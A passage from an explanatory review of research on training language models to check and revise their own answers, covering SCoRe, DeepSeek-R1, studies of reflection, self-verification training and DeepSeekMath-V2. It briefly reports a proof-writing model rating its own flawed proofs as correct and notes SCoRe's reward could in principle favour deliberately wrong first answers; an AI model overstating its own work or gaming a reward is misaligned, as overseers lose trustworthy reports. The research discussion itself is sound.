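| Pairs, with right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

STaR's examples only showed wrong answers being corrected, so the model got no practice at leaving a right answer alone. Adding that practice made it too reluctant to change its answers. In the last row, revision didn't make any wrong answers right or any right answers wrong. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse".

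The other problem is that a model's mistakes change as it learns. With more training on the pairs, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its new ones. The same thing happened with code. A version of Gemini 1.0 Pro trained on pairs repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by another model, up from 47.3% before training, but revising its own programs lowered its score from 56.1% to 54.3%.

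### SCoRe

Reinforcement learning deals with the second problem because the model learns from answers it has just produced, but it doesn't prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the model for a correct second answer, both answers became more accurate, but the gap in accuracy between them did not grow. A model can earn the full reward on its training problems by getting the first answer right and repeating it, so the reward does not favor learning to correct mistakes.

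Their method, SCoRe, has two stages:

1. The model earns a reward only for its second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't raise its reward by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to improve on it.
2. The model earns a reward for both answers, plus a bonus for progress between them.

If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward in the second stage, leaving out a small penalty for drifting from the original model, is

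$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1)$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant, ideally above 1. With $\alpha = 2$, for example, the four possible outcomes earn:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

Changing a right answer to a wrong one now receives the lowest reward. A wrong answer followed by a right one receives a higher reward than two right answers, so the training could in principle encourage wrong first answers. There was no sign of this on MATH, where first-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

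Revision then raised accuracy to 64.4%. After training, the recovery rate rose from 9.7% to 14.5% and the harm rate fell from 30.0% to 2.3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. At these rates, revision would raise the accuracy of any model that starts below about 86%.

The model's ability to correct itself improved more in programming. It was trained on one set of problems, MBPP, and tested on another, HumanEval. Revision raised its score from 52.4% to 64.6%, and the reported shares imply that it fixed 32% of its faulty programs, compared with 17% before training.

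Kumar and colleagues emphasise that their training method, SCoRe, improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points. Before training, revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, partly because the instruction hinted at an error. After training, revision raised accuracy by 4.4 points. A stricter comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning for a single answer, which reached 61.8%. SCoRe's revised answers beat that by 2.6 points, or 13 of the 500 test problems, but required generating a second answer. Revision also compared well with voting. With 32 solutions per problem, a plain vote added 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 solutions, each revised once, added 10.5.

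The gains are modest, but the experiment meets the conditions that Kamoi and colleagues set for a fair test. The same model answered and revised, with no answer key at either step. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of revision, so later rounds may work less well.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Most reasoning models get no separate training in revision. They learn from whether the final answer is correct, and any checking has to develop within a single chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this in unusual detail. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, using problems in mathematics, code and logic. Simple rules set the reward, mainly by checking the answer (for example, whether the final number matched the key or the program passed its tests) and also by checking that the reasoning and answer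 were in the right format.

For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, and the training compared each one's reward with the average for the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

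During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches, although no one had given it examples of these. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became more common. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version stopped and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation.

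The finished R1 is weaker evidence that such habits arise on their own. DeepSeek trained it before reinforcement learning on several thousand chains of thought that people and another model had rewritten in a conversational first person, including reflection and verification. DeepSeek says this vivid style mainly reflects the company's own engineering and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

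### Whether reflection changes the answer

A model that writes "wait" and reconsiders may still return to its first answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to mark every point where a chain reached a possible answer, and treated everything after the first such point as reflection.

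More than 90% of the reflections left the answer as it was, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17–48% of the text but added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the gain from reflection. It raised the first-answer accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model by 7.7 points but the gain from reflection by only 0.1 points. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

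Training on examples of reflection did improve other models, but unexpectedly, it mostly improved their first answers. Kang and colleagues cut chains off after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then trained two ordinary models on each version with the same total amount of text. Models trained on the longest version scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, and almost all of the difference was in the first answers. Replacing confirmations in the training chains with real corrections did not change how often the models corrected themselves.

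These results count against the idea that reasoning models succeed mainly by catching errors in finished answers. The 90% figure is weaker evidence against this idea than it seems, because a model that is usually right should usually confirm its answer. The important measure is the share of wrong answers it fixes. When Kang and colleagues made Qwen3-8B stop at its first candidate answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. If the automatic detector stopped it at the right places, continuing had corrected a net fifth of the wrong first answers, a larger share than SCoRe's 14.5%.

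Their definition also leaves out corrections a model makes before reaching a possible answer. A chain that drops a bad substitution halfway through counts as getting the problem right the first time. Models may do much of their useful checking at this stage. *FoE* (2026) reports that reflection removes few errors overall, but that models correct themselves better within their first solution than in later ones. The recoveries from inserted errors described earlier also mostly happened partway through a solution.

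d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach anywhere in the chain. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning and had GPT-4o label more than a million chains. Only about 6% contained such a change, and the share didn't grow with training. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B was right in 28% of the chains with a change and 66% of those without.

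Models may change course more often on hard problems, which would produce the same pattern. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, comparing chains for the same problem shrank the gap from 18 points to 8. The remaining gap could exist because changing course does harm, or because models tend to change course in attempts that are already going badly. The training was also light, raising this model's accuracy only from 31% to 35%, so the study provides little evidence about models that have had far more of it.

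Telling the 1.5-billion-parameter model to reconsider worked better, raising its accuracy on mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. The reported counts give a recovery rate of 23.3% and a harm rate of 22.8%. These rates are nearly equal, so the model gained only because most of its initial answers were wrong. At these rates, a model that started with more than about half its answers right would have lost accuracy.

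*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) also finds that reflection after an answer is mostly shallow, but reports that prompting for fuller reflection fixed 69.3% of cases in which self-correction had failed. This figure covers only answers already known to be wrong, so it doesn't count any correct answers that the same prompt would make wrong.

### Training a model to judge answers

A reward for the final answer trains checking only indirectly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded checking directly in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. Three versions of Qwen2.5 solved mathematics problems, and a program marked the solutions against an answer key. The models then classified each solution as right or wrong, and earned a reward only when the classification was correct. Half of the solutions in each batch were right and half wrong, so a model that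 accepted every solution would earn a reward only half the time.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same models in the usual way, with a reward for solving the problems. They then tested every version on judging another model's solutions and on solving problems from six sets.

| Model | Training | Correct verdicts | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Solving | 46.0% | 20.2% | 1,604 |
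| 1.5B | Judging | 62.3% | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| 3B | Solving | 55.2% | 28.5% | 3,273 |
| 3B | Judging | 65.7% | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| 7B | Solving | 68.8% | 38.9% | 4,458 |
| 7B | Judging | 69.5% | 38.4% | 1,152 |

Models trained to judge solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, with much shorter chains of thought. One likely reason is that judging a solution often requires working through the problem. The models trained to judge were also better at continuing a solution that contained planted mistakes. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best overall results, with averages of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%.

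Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check its answers. Their results support this only for the two smaller models. Training to solve problems barely changed how accurately the smallest model judged its answers, and it made the 3-billion-parameter model less accurate. The largest model's accuracy at judging rose from 64.5% to 68.8%, nearly matching the version trained to judge, so the difference between the two kinds of training may disappear in bigger models. The table reports only the share of correct verdicts, not how often the models accepted wrong answers.

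DeepSeek applied the same idea to mathematical proofs, where a matching final answer isn't enough to show that the reasoning is correct. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that their proof-writing model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws. They addressed this problem in several steps.

First, mathematicians scored sample proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and a checker learned to predict their scores. But the checker could give a bad proof the right score while pointing to a fault it had hallucinated. The researchers therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. Adding its verdicts to the first checker's reward raised the average quality of the first checker's reports, as rated by the second, from 0.85 to 0.96, without making the scores less accurate.

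The proof-writing model then learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. If both are in the right format, the reward is

$$0.76 \times \text{proof score} + 0.24 \times \text{assessment score}$$

The assessment scores well if it agrees with the checker and reports real faults. A worthless proof that the model calls perfect scores 0. The same proof with its faults correctly described scores 0.24, and a sound proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. The model therefore scores higher if it admits a flaw than if it hides it, and higher still if it fixes the flaw.

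As the proofs improved, their faults became harder for people to find. The researchers had the checker examine each proof many times and the second checker review any faults it reported. If the second checker confirmed none of them, the proof counted as correct. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

In the final test, the model kept a pool of proofs for each problem, checked each proof 64 times and rewrote the best ones, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90. Experts graded the proofs, so these results don't depend on the model's own assessment. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof.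 This is strong evidence that training can teach a model to check its own reasoning, at least in mathematics and with a lot of computation.

### Training without an answer key

All of these methods start with outside judgments from an answer key, a set of tests or mathematicians. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, asked how much a model can learn from its own judgments alone. They used Google's Gemma 3 models and puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. The model answered puzzles, then judged each answer several times under a different prompt. Training made the model more likely to give answers it had consistently accepted and less likely to give those it had consistently rejected. In another version, the model first criticised and revised its answers, then was trained on pairs in which it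 had rejected an answer and accepted the revision.

The table gives accuracy after one round of training. The column for the model's own verdicts shows the best result from four settings for how consistent those verdicts had to be.

| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revisions | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
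| 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model gained almost nothing from using its own verdicts. When trained with revisions, the middle model achieved 72% of the gain possible with the answer key, and the largest achieved 87%. Larger models may need the key less, though Qi and colleagues trained no model above 12 billion parameters with revisions.

Each additional round helped the 4-billion-parameter model less. Three rounds of training on its own verdicts brought it to 44.1%, while two such rounds followed by one with the answer key brought it to 52.6%. Training on its own verdicts made the model right more often on a single attempt, but hardly changed the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right. The model became more consistent on puzzles it could already solve, but learned to solve few new ones.

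Gains were smaller on ordinary problems. After the model trained on a broad set of questions, including proofs and science questions with no simple answer to check, its score on MATH problems rose from 75.8% to 77.4%, while its GSM8K score barely changed. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model can't reliably tell sound open-ended reasoning from reasoning that is merely plausible.

Training a model on its own unfiltered answers can make it worse. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), a model trained on a random selection of its GSM8K solutions, and its accuracy on MATH problems fell from 45.5% to 41.4% by the fifth round. Accuracy reached about 47% when the model trained only on solutions with correct answers, and 51.2% when the reasoning also had to pass checks, even though those checks discarded a third of the solutions with correct answers.

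### From mathematics to facts

One difficulty in applying this kind of training to facts is deciding what to reward. Trivia questions have answer keys, but a biography or a legal summary makes dozens of claims that no simple rule can mark. Developers can instead supply a source to check the claims against. For example, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a method that trains on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages.

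Training does not solve the other problem. However well a model learns to look for mistakes, it still has nothing to check its answer against when asked for someone's birthday.

Few studies have directly tested whether the skill carries over to factual questions, and their results are mixed. DeepSeek reported R1's score on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, at each stage of training. R1-Zero answered 30.3% correctly. The first version of R1, which had trained on the rewritten chains, scored 17.8%. Reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics, code and logic, then raised the score to 28.2%, and the finished model reached 30.1%. Reinforcement learning clearly improved recall, but mostly by restoring accuracy lost through training on the rewritten chains. The scores count only correct answers, so they don't show whether the model gave fewer false ones.

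In broader comparisons, training on mathematics improves performance on some other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics also tends to help with other tasks, whereas training models to imitate worked solutions often harms their performance on tasks that don't involve reasoning. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on mathematics textbooks raised scores by 1.7 points on a test of finding information in documents and by 2.3 points on a test of learning from supplied material, but neither test requires a model to judge what it remembers.

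Training on facts themselves has a more direct effect. As described earlier, Ma and Hewitt improved recall by rewarding right answers to trivia questions. Scores on HotpotQA also improved, with the share of answers that exactly matched the key rising from 7.5% to 17.0%. The share of responses that recalled the right answer rose only from 25.5% to 27.6%, so much of the first gain may have come from better formatting. *KnowRL* (2025) adds factual supervision to reinforcement learning and finds that science and mathematics scores stay level or rise slightly, so training for factual accuracy need not weaken reasoning.

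None of these results shows a model learning to catch its own false memories. Kumar and colleagues tested SCoRe only on mathematics and code, and Chen and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings hold outside mathematics. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives some reason for doubt, because it found that prompting a model to reflect significantly lowered accuracy on HotpotQA. On questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most of the model's sampled answers were wrong and often did harm when at least half were right.

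Teaching a model to withdraw doubtful answers looks more achievable than teaching it to correct them. The classifiers described earlier could often detect wrong answers from a model's internal states, so training has a signal to use. Just as DeepSeek rewarded a model for admitting that a proof was flawed, training on factual questions could give partial credit for "I don't know". This requires an answer key during training, but the model doesn't need to look anything up afterwards.
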